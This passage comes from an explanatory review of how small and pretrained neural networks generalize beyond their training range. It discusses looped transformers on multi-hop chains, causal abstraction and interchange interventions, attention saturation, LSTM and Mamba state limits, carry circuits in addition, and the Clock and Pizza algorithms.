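These shallow networks were trained separately, so the table does not show the same procedure failing for lack of layers. A more direct test would keep the weights fixed and add steps. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) does this with recurrent-depth transformers, which pass their vectors through the same block of layers several times. The number of loops can change after training without changing the weights.

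Kohli and colleagues trained networks that loop through a block of four layers, using facts about 200 entities and 10 relations. Training moved on to longer chains whenever the network reached 95 percent accuracy on the current length. A network trained with six loops learned chains of up to 13 hops, and one trained with eight loops learned up to 16. Both did poorly on longer chains when run with the same number of loops as in training, but with more loops the first reached 17 hops and the second 24. The same procedure had needed more loops to finish those longer chains.

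Networks trained with four loops or fewer gained nothing from extra loops. The benefit also depended on the weights' starting values. Kohli and colleagues started certain weights at zero to keep training stable. When they used standard random values instead, results varied greatly from run to run.

Kohli and colleagues found that extra loops eventually did harm. They measured how far the right answer's logit exceeded the highest logit among the wrong answers. This margin grew with each loop up to a peak and then shrank, whatever the length of the chain, a decline they call overthinking. An unchanged mechanism can thus also leave its operating range by running too many times, since a block that improves an answer at first can later make it worse.

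They also trained ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers, which often learned longer chains than a four-layer one but did not extend to chains longer than those in training. This is probably because each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so a layer that has never had to make a lookup may be unable to make one. A network can therefore have unused layers and still fail at the next hop.

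The same problem can arise in a chain of only two hops. In another experiment, Kohli and colleagues trained networks on 40,000 facts, 5 percent of which never appeared in a two-hop training question. On new questions that combined these held-out facts, an ordinary eight-layer network failed completely, while a four-layer block that ran twice learned to answer them. The ordinary network found the intermediate entity only from the seventh layer on, too late to use it for the second lookup. The failure came partly from too few layers and partly from training, which, according to Kohli and colleagues, had done nothing to make the network store those facts in its later layers.

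### Apparent success at 80 hops

An earlier version of Kohli and colleagues' experiment seemed to produce much better results. Networks trained on chains of up to 40 hops did well even on chains of 80. This suggested that a single layer was completing several hops, so the researchers checked how the networks arrived at their answers.

Using activation patching, another name for the interchange intervention, they swapped one vector at a time from a random 60-hop question into another and measured how much the right answer's lead over its strongest competitor changed. They repeated this for every position in the question and every layer of every loop.

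The largest changes came from positions near the end of the list of relations. Kohli and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned to map the last few relations directly to an answer instead of following the whole chain.

This shortcut worked because a relation could lead from several entities to the same one. Suppose that, among four entities, one relation leads from 1 and 2 to 1, and from 3 and 4 to 2. A second relation leads from both 1 and 2 to 3. Any chain that ends with the first relation followed by the second arrives at 3, regardless of where it began or how many hops came before. A network that has learned this can answer an 80-hop question with that ending as easily as a 40-hop one.

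The patching result is not conclusive by itself. When paths merge like this, even a network that followed every hop could often reach the original answer after a change early in the chain, because the altered path would soon rejoin the original one. The patching also covered only one 60-hop example.

Kohli and colleagues got stronger evidence by changing the data. They rebuilt the facts so that each relation was a permutation, meaning it never leads from two entities to the same one. The last few relations then can't rule out any answer without the result of the earlier hops. On the new data, the eight-loop network learned 16 hops and reached 24 with extra loops, far short of 80.

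The networks' mostly correct answers at 80 hops were poor evidence that the networks could follow a chain of facts, although they would have passed as successful generalization in a test of outputs. The same shortcut would fail on a chain of only three hops if the last two relations left several answers possible.

### Writing out the steps

A model can avoid the limit on a single forward pass by writing intermediate answers, which researchers call chain of thought. Once it has written "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", Robert's name is part of the input to the next pass, which needs only one more lookup. A failure without written steps is therefore weak evidence about what a model can do when it can write them.

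Sanford and colleagues prove that even a one-layer transformer can solve the k-hop induction task if the number of tokens it writes grows in proportion to k. They also prove, without relying on the ring conjecture, that it must write at least k tokens unless the network is large. The required network size is proportional to the input length divided by k⁶, so for 10 hops this lower bound matters only for inputs of well over a million tokens.

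Yuan and colleagues describe written steps as a partial remedy, because harder tasks need more of them. Each step is another chance to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 50-step chain without error about 61 percent of the time. The steps also lengthen the input, which can dilute attention.

### Longer chains in pretrained models

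The networks in these experiments were small, and most learned only invented facts. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pretrained language models with up to 14 billion parameters use more of their layers for longer chains. Each prompt told a short family story, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and the model had to complete a sentence saying how two of the people were related. The stories had 2 to 10 hops, and the model had to answer in a single token, without writing any steps.

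Curth and colleagues converted the vectors from each layer into predictions, as if the network had ended there. In several of the larger models, the right answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference and performed poorly at every length. Patching showed that when the chain was longer, models generally began combining information from different parts of the story earlier. Curth and colleagues call the evidence from pretrained models limited.

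One of these models, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, sometimes failed even though it had enough layers to find the answer. Its middle layers contained the right answer to as many as half of the 10-hop stories, but it output the right answer for only 10 percent, often predicting a blank line instead. Curth and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the prompt's format differed from the one used in the model's training.

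Curth and colleagues also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on stories of up to 10 hops and tested them on stories of 11 to 15. Models kept their accuracy on the longer stories if training adjusted only their attention components, but lost some of it if training changed all their weights. The fully retrained models spread the work over more of their layers, and the researchers suggest that these models may have had no spare capacity for longer chains. The experiment does not isolate this cause, because full retraining also destroyed the models' general language ability.

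The success of the other models is also hard to interpret. The family trees had only three generations, so longer stories contained a larger share of sibling links. Adding a sibling link usually leaves the answer unchanged, so a model that skipped these links could answer many 15-hop stories in far fewer than 15 steps.

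## What the theory of causal abstraction guarantees beyond the tested inputs

A model that skips sibling links can give the same answers as one that follows every hop, so researchers need a standard for saying which procedure a network carries out. Under the theory of causal abstraction, an algorithm counts as a simplified description of a network if it predicts the network's outputs both on ordinary runs and after someone changes the network's internal values.

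In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the test with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The proposed algorithm computes x + y and then adds z. The researcher picks a place in the network that might hold x + y and performs an interchange intervention there, copying the value from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3). The same swap in the algorithm replaces 3 with 9, so its output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, the algorithm passes the test for that pair of inputs.

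Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the general definition. Let τ translate the network's internal state into values of the algorithm's variables, and let ω translate each change to the network into a change to the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(network after change i) = algorithm after change ω(i)

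for every change i in some chosen set. The guarantee reaches exactly as far as that set. Three digits allow 1,000 inputs and 1 million ordered pairs, so a computer can try every swap, and success on all of them is a proof. Nobody can try every prompt to a language model. A successful test there establishes the abstraction only for the inputs and swaps in the test.

### Swaps in the capped adder

The 136 inputs on which the capped adder adds correctly give 136 × 136 = 18,496 ordered pairs. Suppose each swap replaces the sum that the device forms before applying the cap on one input with the corresponding sum from the other input in the pair. The new sum is never above 15, so the cap doesn't change it and the device outputs what the algorithm "a + b" predicts. On these inputs "a + b" is a perfect abstraction of the device, although it mispredicts the device's output for 9 + 8.

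Swapping a different value would reveal the cap. Suppose the device stores its first number before adding, and the tester copies the stored 13 from 13 + 1 into 2 + 9. The algorithm predicts 13 + 9 = 22, but the device outputs 15. Both original sums were below the limit, but the new sum exceeds it. Of the 18,496 possible swaps of the first number, 3,060 fail in this way, about one in six.

An interchange intervention can push a mechanism outside its operating range using only the inputs already tested, which checking outputs alone cannot do. This works only if swapping the chosen variable produces a combination of values outside that range. In a large network, a failed swap is also harder to interpret, because it may combine values that no actual input would produce together.

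### The largest subset on which an algorithm holds

Geiger, Lu and their coauthors also tested a network that judges whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combine quantifiers, negation and modifiers, as in "every silly professor sells not every book". A fine-tuned version of BERT, an early language model from Google, labeled 88.5 percent of new examples correctly, compared with 46 percent for a simpler recurrent network. The proposed algorithm matches the phrases of the two sentences, works out how each pair is related (for example, "angry baker" entails "baker") and combines these relations into an answer.

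Geiger and colleagues did not expect the algorithm to fit everywhere, so they searched for the largest set of examples on which it did. They took 1,000 examples that the network labeled correctly and tried all million ordered pairs at each candidate location. They linked two examples if the network and the algorithm agreed after a swap in either direction, then looked for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. For almost every phrase relation, BERT had a group containing a significant share of the examples, while the recurrent network's groups were much smaller. Geiger and colleagues say their account of BERT's computation is valid only on the inputs where the abstraction holds.

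In the capped adder, for example, if the swaps move the first number, a group passes only when its largest first number and largest second number add up to at most 15. The biggest groups contain 72 of the 136 inputs. One has first numbers up to 7 and second numbers up to 8, and the other has those limits reversed. The search would therefore report a smaller region than the one in which the device adds correctly, and the choice between the two groups would be arbitrary.

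The difficulty is greater for sentences because the group is a list of examples rather than a rule, so someone with a new sentence can't tell whether it belongs without running the swaps. The criterion was also lenient, since only one swap in a group had to change the algorithm's answer. When two examples share the same phrase relation, swapping it changes nothing in the algorithm, so a location with no influence on the output would also pass. The contrast between BERT and the recurrent network is therefore better evidence than the size of any one group.

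### Any algorithm fits if the map is free

A network need not store a variable in one neuron or one group of neurons. Later methods therefore use an alignment map, which converts a layer's vector into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of those coordinates and converts the result back. Most researchers use linear maps, which amount to rotating or reflecting the vector, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any map that has an inverse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this freedom any algorithm is an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

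1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images qualify.
2. Different inputs always produce different values in every layer. Transformers with random starting weights have this property with probability one if their arithmetic is exact.
3. In every layer, for each possible answer, some setting of the values makes the network give that answer without a tie.
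4. The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in an order that fits the algorithm's steps, and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
5. The network solves the task on every input in the set.

Because of the fifth assumption, "any algorithm" means any algorithm whose outputs match the network's on those inputs. The theorem also covers only swaps of values that can result from those inputs or from earlier swaps among them.

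The proof uses the fact that there are far more real numbers than inputs. The inputs produce only countably many vectors in a layer, so a map can assign them new coordinates, each of which identifies the whole vector. Each coordinate then contains enough information to work out any variable the algorithm has computed so far, so the researcher can choose which of these variables it represents.

A swap mixes coordinates from different vectors. If the network never produces that mixture by itself, the inverse map can send it to any vector not already in use. The mixture determines the algorithm's answer, and uncountably many vectors lead the network to give that answer. The inverse map sends the mixture to one of them, so the remaining layers output that answer. Sutter and colleagues build such a map for each layer in turn.

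The lookup table that stores the adder's 136 answers illustrates the problem. Someone claims that the table adds column by column and carries a 1 when necessary. To test this, a researcher tries to copy the carry from 9 + 5 into 2 + 3, which should change the answer from 5 to 15 if the claim is true. The table has no carry to copy, but a free map can assign the combination "2 + 3 with the carry from 9 + 5" to the table's entry for 15. The table then displays 15 as predicted, even though the map did all the column addition.

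A swap that targets a carry can distinguish an adder from a table only if the researcher restricts the map. If the map is unrestricted, "a + b" and "min(a + b, 15)" are both abstractions of the capped adder on the 136 inputs, and both are also abstractions of the table. Adding 9 + 8 to the set would rule out "a + b", but only because the capped adder outputs 15 instead of 17. An abstraction claim with an unrestricted map therefore gives a tester no more information about new inputs than the recorded outputs do.

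### Maps that supply the algorithm

The theorem guarantees that such maps exist, but not that training can find them. Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity and measured how often a network's output after a swap matched the algorithm's.

Sutter and colleagues trained two small networks to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which is logically the same as "Q and (P or R)". They trained one network to hold the intermediate values of the first formula and the other to hold those of the second, so they knew which formula was right for each network. In the layer where they had built in the formula, linear maps identified the right one, which scored perfectly in both networks, while the wrong one scored about 75 percent in the first and 65 percent in the second. With non-linear maps, the wrong formula scored almost as well as the right one.

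Sutter and colleagues also used indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which a model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps fitted this algorithm perfectly to Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, the most complex map scored nearly 100 percent at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The untrained networks violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not cover this result. Much of the ability must have come from the maps, because they were trained to produce the algorithm's answers.

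On a task that compares pairs of vectors, Sutter and colleagues had more trouble fitting an algorithm that just copies the first vector and then does the rest in one step. The theorem implies that a suitable map exists, but every map they trained scored about 50 percent. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 swaps matched more than 99 percent of them. When trained on 1.28 million, it did not exceed 55 percent even on those training swaps. This suggests that it had memorized the small set but lacked the capacity to memorize the large one.

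Memorization probably also explains the success with random language models. The test sentences for those maps differed from the training sentences but shared many names with them. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely separate names, they could no longer fit the algorithm to the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear one reasonably well.

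### Descriptions in native terms

Philosophers faced a similar problem long before neural networks could do these tasks. If a physical system implements a computation whenever some mapping connects their states, then far too many systems count as implementing it. Such arguments convinced many philosophers that the mapping must meet stricter conditions.

Geiger, Harding and Icard show that the formal theory alone doesn't determine the right terms for describing a circuit. One of their circuits takes four bits, checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and then checks whether the two results agree. A second circuit stores the result for the first two bits and computes the final answer directly, without storing the result for the last two. But we can recover that result by checking whether the stored first result and the final answer agree. A one-to-one translation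 therefore turns the second circuit into the first, and the translation is exact under the theory.

They argue that generalization and prediction are the most useful way to approach such questions. This suggests a reply to the theorem. An algorithm encoded in terms native to the system, meaning values that the system's own later steps use, may guide predictions on unobserved inputs. A map that assigns each tested vector separately can't be used to predict anything about a new one. The experiment with separate names supports this reply, since only the trained model passed. Huang and colleagues also found that the presence of familiar internal variables helped predict correct answers on altered inputs, which supports it too.

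The reply is incomplete as a criterion, though, because a researcher can find out whether a description predicts behavior on unobserved inputs only by testing some of those inputs. Success with new names is good evidence about other new names, but weaker evidence about sentences with three people or with a thousand words between the two mentions of John.

Restricting the map to simple functions doesn't fill the gap either. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear maps when there is reason to believe the network encodes the relevant information linearly, but they admit they can't formally justify their own leaning toward that view. In their experiments, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even these maps may have contributed to the score.

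The capped adder is a harder case for the reply because it involves no complicated map. The device stores the sum in one place and uses it in the next step, so the sum is clearly native. The algorithms "a + b" and "min(a + b, 15)" both use this sum and agree on all 136 tested inputs and every swap of the sum, but they disagree at 9 + 8. Native terms give the tester a reason to reject an algorithm that exists only in the map, but not the criterion they still need for how far an accepted algorithm extends.

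### A simplified description that stops matching

A network can also depart from its simplified description without any built-in cap. Consider a variant of a small network that Geiger, Harding and Icard use to illustrate abstraction. It takes four numbers and computes two gaps, p = |x₁ − x₂| and q = |x₃ − x₄|. It then answers "same" if

|p − q| ≤ 0.99 · (p + q)

and "different" otherwise. When every input is 0 or 1, this network does the same job as their first circuit. It answers "same" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. The match is exact on all 16 inputs and on all 256 swaps of the first gap, and the map is simple, since a gap of zero means "equal" and a gap of one means "unequal".

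The circuit's description also makes sense for other numbers, and it usually holds for them. If one pair is equal and the other is not, the network correctly answers "different", however small the gap between the unequal numbers. If both pairs are unequal, the correct answer is "same", and the network gives it unless one gap is more than 199 times the other. For example, with x = (1, 0, 0.004, 0), the gaps are 1 and 0.004. The left side of the inequality is 0.996 and the right side is about 0.994, so the network wrongly answers "different".

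With the weights and the map fixed, how often the network and the description disagree depends only on the inputs. Suppose the two numbers in each pair are equal half the time and otherwise drawn at random between 0 and 1. The network and the description then disagree on about one in 600 inputs, so the description looks nearly perfect. If the second pair is rescaled to make the gap between its numbers a thousand times smaller, the network and the description disagree on about seven in eight of the inputs where both pairs are unequal.

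A score for how well a simplified model matches a network is therefore an average over a particular distribution of inputs. The score can be high even if the model and the network disagree almost completely on some inputs that are rare in that distribution.

### Abstractions that hold over a range of environments

One way to guarantee that an abstraction holds under new conditions is to include those conditions in its definition. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) does this for causal models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus random noise. It calls the probability distribution of the noise the environment. An exact abstraction has to hold in one fixed environment, a uniform abstraction in all environments, and a robust abstraction in a chosen set of them. Learning a uniform abstraction from data isn't feasible, because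 it would require data from infinitely many environments.

Felekis and colleagues learn an approximate version from data collected in a single environment for each of the two models. They represent the abstraction by a matrix T, which converts the detailed model's variables into those of the simpler one, and choose T to solve

minimize over T: the maximum, over environments within distance ε of the observed one, of the average error over interventions

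The error is the difference between the result of changing the detailed model and then translating the outcome into the simpler model, and the result of making the corresponding change directly in the simpler model. Setting ε to zero gives the usual approach, which assumes that the environment stays fixed. A larger ε covers more environments. Felekis and colleagues derive bounds that guide the choice of ε and limit the worst-case error. They report that their method outperformed existing ones when environments shifted.

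Unlike the other results, this one gives a guarantee beyond the observed data, but the guarantee applies to average error within a chosen distance. The distance between two distributions is the root mean square of how far probability would have to move to turn one into the other. Moving 1 percent of the probability by 10 units gives a distance of √(0.01 × 10²) = 1.

Suppose the capped adder's tested sums are all 10, and in a new environment, at distance 1 from the tested one, 1 percent of them are 20. The device outputs 15 for each sum of 20, so "a + b" is off by 5 on those inputs but by 0.05 on average. A guarantee that the average error stays below 0.1 would hold even though the algorithm would be wrong every time the sum was 20.

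The calculation also needs the functions that turn noise into outcomes. If a researcher estimated the adder's function from sums below 15, the estimate would leave out the cap, so the worst case computed from it would also ignore the cap. A neural network's function is fully known, since anyone with the weights can run it on any input. For a language model, the harder step would be choosing a distance between distributions of prompts that measures how far a longer prompt, or one in another language, is from those already tested.

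## Experiments on small networks run beyond their trained range

With a small network, researchers can push one property of the input, such as the size of the numbers, past the training range while keeping the weights and everything else the same. If the network fails, wrong outputs alone rarely show whether it is still carrying out the steps that worked before, so researchers also need to measure its internal values on the inputs that failed.

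### A large number among small ones

Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, trained small transformers on two tasks. In the first, the input lists several values of x with the matching values of f(x) = ax + b, and the network must output f(x) for a new x. Since a and b vary between inputs, the network has to infer the function from the examples, which researchers call in-context learning. In the second, the network must classify whether every number in a list is positive. The training values came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so nearly all lay between −3 and 3.

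These networks multiply each input number by a learned vector instead of using a vocabulary of tokens, so 70 gets a vector seventy times as long as the vector for 1. The proof that attention weights must disperse relied on a finite vocabulary to keep the scores bounded. The scores in these networks have no such bound, so the weights can fail in the opposite way, by concentrating on one item.

Suppose an attention head scores each number in a list at 0.2 times its value. For the list 1, 0.5, −1, the softmax weights are 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26, so the negative number has a clear effect on the head's output. If 70 replaces the 1, the weight on 70 exceeds 0.99999 and the weight on −1 falls below one in a million. The head still computes scores and weights the same way, but it passes almost no information about the negative number to later layers.

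Naim and colleagues examined attention on one failing input of this kind. The attention layer put nearly all its weight on a 70 in the list, and the network wrongly answered that every number was positive. When the input was a single number, the network always gave the right sign, even for numbers drawn with a standard deviation of 29, so large values did not prevent it from identifying the sign. Networks without MLPs failed in the same way as complete ones, which also suggests that attention causes the failure.

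For the function task, Naim and colleagues drew only the first x from a wider distribution and left everything else as in training.

| Standard deviation of the first x | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00006 |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 2.20 |

A single very large number can make the network's answers worse than always answering 0, which would give an average squared error of 2. Naim and colleagues attribute this to the same saturation of softmax, but their attention map comes from the list task, so their explanation for functions is an inference. Their derivation also leaves out the rescaling that networks of the GPT-2 type normally apply to each vector before attention. This rescaling should remove much of the difference in length, at least in the first layer. The attention map is therefore better evidence than the derivation.

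The proposed remedy, Scaled Signed Averaging (SSA), replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly. It converts a positive score s to (1 + bs)ⁿ, where the network learns b and n. For scores of 2 and 1, softmax gives the first a weight of 0.73, which rises to 0.99995 if both scores become ten times larger. With b = 1 and n = 2, SSA's weight rises only from 0.69 to 0.78. SSA reduced errors on both tasks, but the networks had to be trained with it from the start and may have learned a different procedure. Raising the temperature of softmax did not help, perhaps because training can cancel a fixed temperature by enlarging the network's weights. None of these remedies fixes a trained network without changing its procedure.

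A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B handled large numbers in the list task but not longer lists. This fits the explanation, because a language model receives numbers as text, so a larger number does not produce a proportionally longer vector.

### Counting in a memory cell

A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a state of fixed size between steps. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older recurrent design, the state includes memory cells that follow the rule

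new cell value = f · old cell value + i · c

The gates f and i lie between 0 and 1, and the candidate c lies between −1 and 1. If both gates are 1, and c is +1 for every "a" and −1 for every "b", the cell holds the number of a's minus the number of b's.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained an LSTM to accept strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. It generalized well up to n = 256. Beyond that, it rejected correct strings and accepted strings with one b too many.

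The count drifts because the functions that produce f, i and c reach their extreme values only in the limit. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that goes up by 0.99 for each "a" and down by 0.98 for each "b". Each pair leaves 0.01 behind, and after enough pairs it takes an extra "b" to bring the cell back to zero, which matches the error they observed. If the network tolerates a remainder of up to half a step, a first failure just after n = 256 implies a drift of about 0.002 per pair. The LSTM correctly classified all the random strings it was tested on with n up to about 200, so that test did not reveal the drift.

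Weiss and colleagues also plotted the cells while the network read 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's, a string it misclassified. One cell still counted up and then down, so the mechanism was working on an input where the network failed, but it had an error too small to matter on short strings.

Simpler recurrent networks pass the whole state through tanh at every step, which squeezes it between −1 and 1. Suppose such a network adds 0.1 for each symbol and then applies tanh. The state is 0.590 after ten symbols and 0.598 after eleven, and from about twenty symbols on it hardly moves from 0.61, so counts of 30 and 40 produce nearly the same state. Training can produce smaller steps that suit the counts in the training data, but Weiss and colleagues point out that larger counts will soon push the state out of the range where this works.

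An LSTM avoids this in its cell but usually applies tanh when it reads the cell out. Zero is easy to recognize, because tanh(0) is 0 and tanh(1) is 0.76. However, tanh(10) and tanh(11) both round to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the network cannot use the tanh output to tell 10 from 11, even if the cell holds the right number. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) describes how neighboring counts can come to differ by less than the precision of the layer that classifies the string. It also notes that saturation makes the gates more stable and the cell more consistent, so the same property can keep the count accurate and make it unreadable.

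### A state that holds too much

Mamba-2, a more recent kind of recurrent network called a state-space model, has a similar update rule. At each token it multiplies its state by a retention factor between 0 and 1 and adds new information. In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether Mamba-2 models of different sizes could recall a five-digit passkey from a long text. All but the smallest were nearly perfect within 8,000 tokens, the reported training length, but did poorly or failed completely beyond 16,000.

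The models failed to retrieve the passkey even when it was very recent, so it had not faded. The state stores each item along some direction, and only a limited number of directions don't overlap. Once the state holds too many items, reading one also picks up parts of the others. Chen and colleagues found heads that still held the first token at more than 99.7 percent of its original strength after 8,000 tokens. On a long text containing only line breaks, the mean and variance of some heads' states changed sharply once the text exceeded the training length.

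Two methods made the network forget without retraining it. The first multiplied every retention factor by 0.9999 and the strength of new information by 0.75. The change to the retention factors alone cuts an item to 45 percent of its usual strength after 8,000 tokens and to 4 percent after 32,000. The second method used a sliding window. Because the state is a weighted sum over past tokens, this method can subtract exactly what the tokens before the window contributed, which leaves the state that the recent tokens alone would have produced.

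Both methods reduced the rise in the model's loss on long texts, although the first worsened predictions on short texts. The sliding-window result is the strongest evidence in these experiments that a learned procedure remained intact outside its trained range, because the network predicted better with the same weights once its state again resembled those from training. However, the improvement was in average loss, which is weaker evidence than restored passkey recall.

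A broader explanation is that recurrent networks fail on states they never reached in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) tested this idea on several designs in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*. They give the training length of the official Mamba-2 models as 2,048 tokens, not 8,000. In the smallest of these models, the standard deviation of the state nearly doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192.

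They continued training the models on sequences that began with the final state of another sequence instead of an empty state. After 500 steps of this, about 0.1 percent of the original training, models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens worked at 128,000. The retrained Mamba-2 had a larger state than the original at almost every position, so size alone had not caused the failure. This result shows that training can widen the operating range, but because the extra training changed the weights, it is weaker evidence than the sliding window about what the original network was doing.

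### A carry that crosses several columns

In 555 + 446 = 1001, the units produce a carry, which passes through the tens and the hundreds and becomes the thousands digit. A transformer that writes its answer from left to right must account for this carry before it writes the first digit.

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) reconstructs how a one-layer transformer adds two five-digit numbers. The transformer's attention heads collect pairs of digits from the same column, and its MLP appears to combine them. For a digit in the middle of the answer, the circuit uses that column's pair and the next two pairs to the right. Quirke and Barez predicted from this that the network would be unreliable when a carry has to cross several columns, and they found that it was.

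Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, report that the one-layer network answers 555 + 446 with 0901. They describe the network by a simpler rule, which adds each pair of digits, plus 1 if the pair to the right sums to at least 10 by itself.

| Column | Sum of the pair | Carry that should arrive | Correct digit | Digit under the simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
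| Units | 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two published descriptions don't quite agree, since a network following the three-pair rule would get the hundreds digit right and answer 0001. In both descriptions, the thousands digit is wrong because no information about the units reaches it.

This rule never covered long carries. The numbers are no longer than those in training, and the digits are in familiar positions. When two random three-digit numbers are added, the units produce a carry that crosses both of the next columns in only about one sum in 220, which helps explain how the network could reach 99 percent accuracy. Quirke and Barez report the effect of ablating heads on sums without carries, but for long carries they report only the loss. We can therefore only infer that the same circuit runs on the failing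 sums, but the inference is a good one because the failure was predicted from the circuit in advance.

Adding more long carries to the training data did not reduce the one-layer network's loss. Quirke and colleagues then trained networks with two or three layers on data with extra long carries, and most got fewer than 10 sums in a million wrong. These networks learned a better rule than the one-layer network's. They sort each pair of digits into three classes: it produces a carry, it doesn't, or it adds up to 9 and whether it carries depends on the columns to its right. In 555 + 446, the hundreds and the tens are undecided and the units produce a carry, so the thousands digit must be 1. Interchange interventions on four of the networks confirmed that changing only the deciding carry changed exactly the digit it should.

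### Familiar sums in unfamiliar positions

An addition rule can also fail because the digits are in unfamiliar places. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained a tiny transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, in the form 49+07=056. It answered 92 percent correctly. When Shintani added a leading zero to each number, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08 percent, even though the numbers and carries were the same. Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the wider one to 44 percent.

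Genuine three-digit sums then revealed a second problem. In the sum of two two-digit numbers, the hundreds digit is 1 if the tens produce a carry and 0 if they don't. A network can therefore treat that position as a carry signal and be right on every training sum, much like the capped adder below its limit. For 241 + 320, it would write 0 instead of 5. Even after training on both layouts, networks got almost no three-digit sums right. Shintani found that on test sums where the carry signal differs from the true digit, the networks' logits strongly favored the carry signal. The networks also attended mostly to the lower digits. These measurements support the explanation, but Shintani did not reconstruct the full circuit, and every repair involved further training.

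*From Interpolation to Extrapolation* (2023) shows a transformer's attention as it fails to add 1 to a 20-digit number, writing the lowest digit first. The answer was right up to the hundred-thousands digit. Attention moved along the number one digit at a time up to the same point, then stopped following the digits in order. The error seems to occur because attention no longer supplies the right digits, although the match between attention and errors does not prove this. But in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), attention fell sharply on one task when the problems were two to four times as long as in training, with no visible drop in performance. A stronger test would be to direct attention to the right digits on a failing input and check whether the answer becomes correct.

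Networks can add longer numbers much more easily when labels show which digits belong together. A common method puts the same letter in front of the digits in each column. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) lists earlier results in which a transformer without positional encodings went from 10 digits in training to 11 in testing, one with letters went from 30 to 45, and one with letters and several other aids went from 40 to 100. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports that without the letters, no position encoding worked much beyond the training length. Position is clearly a large part of the difficulty. But the networks that used letters were also trained with them, so they may have learned a different procedure from networks trained without them.

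A test can separate the effects of unfamiliar positions and long carries by keeping the length of the numbers fixed and varying only the carries. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) did this with networks trained first on sums of up to 10 digits, then on their own answers to sums of up to 19 digits. Networks that wrote the lowest digit first were nearly perfect however long the carry was, but those that wrote the highest digit first fell to 80 percent accuracy when a carry crossed 20 columns. Unfamiliar positions can't explain that fall, because sums with short carries used the same positions.

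For large language models, most evidence of this kind comes from outputs. *AI-rithmetic* (2026), for example, sorts wrong answers into those that suggest misaligned columns and those that suggest a mistaken carry. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fits a formula that assumes a model uses the same procedure for numbers of every length. The formula matched the addition accuracy of two models, but it matched Gemini Pro's only when the prompt forced the model to follow a specific digit-by-digit method. This suggests that Gemini Pro normally changes its method as the numbers get longer, though no one measured its internal values to check.

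## Experiments in which different learned algorithms give the same answers

If a model can add correctly using different methods, researchers can't tell from its answers alone which one it used. To study how much methods can vary, they often use modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed limit called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 when the modulus is 12.

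Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Among the networks that answered every test question correctly, some seemed to use the Clock, an algorithm that earlier researchers had found, while others seemed to use a new one that Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Both algorithms place each number on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, the number t is at an angle of 30t degrees, and its vector is the cosine and sine of that angle. The vector for 10 is (0.50, −0.87), and the vector for 3 is (0, 1).

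The Clock adds the two angles, A and B, by multiplying coordinates:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

For 10 + 3 this gives (0.87, 0.50), which is the position of 1. The Clock then scores each candidate answer by the dot product of this vector with the candidate's own vector. The right answer, 1, has a score of 1. Its neighbors, 0 and 2, score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

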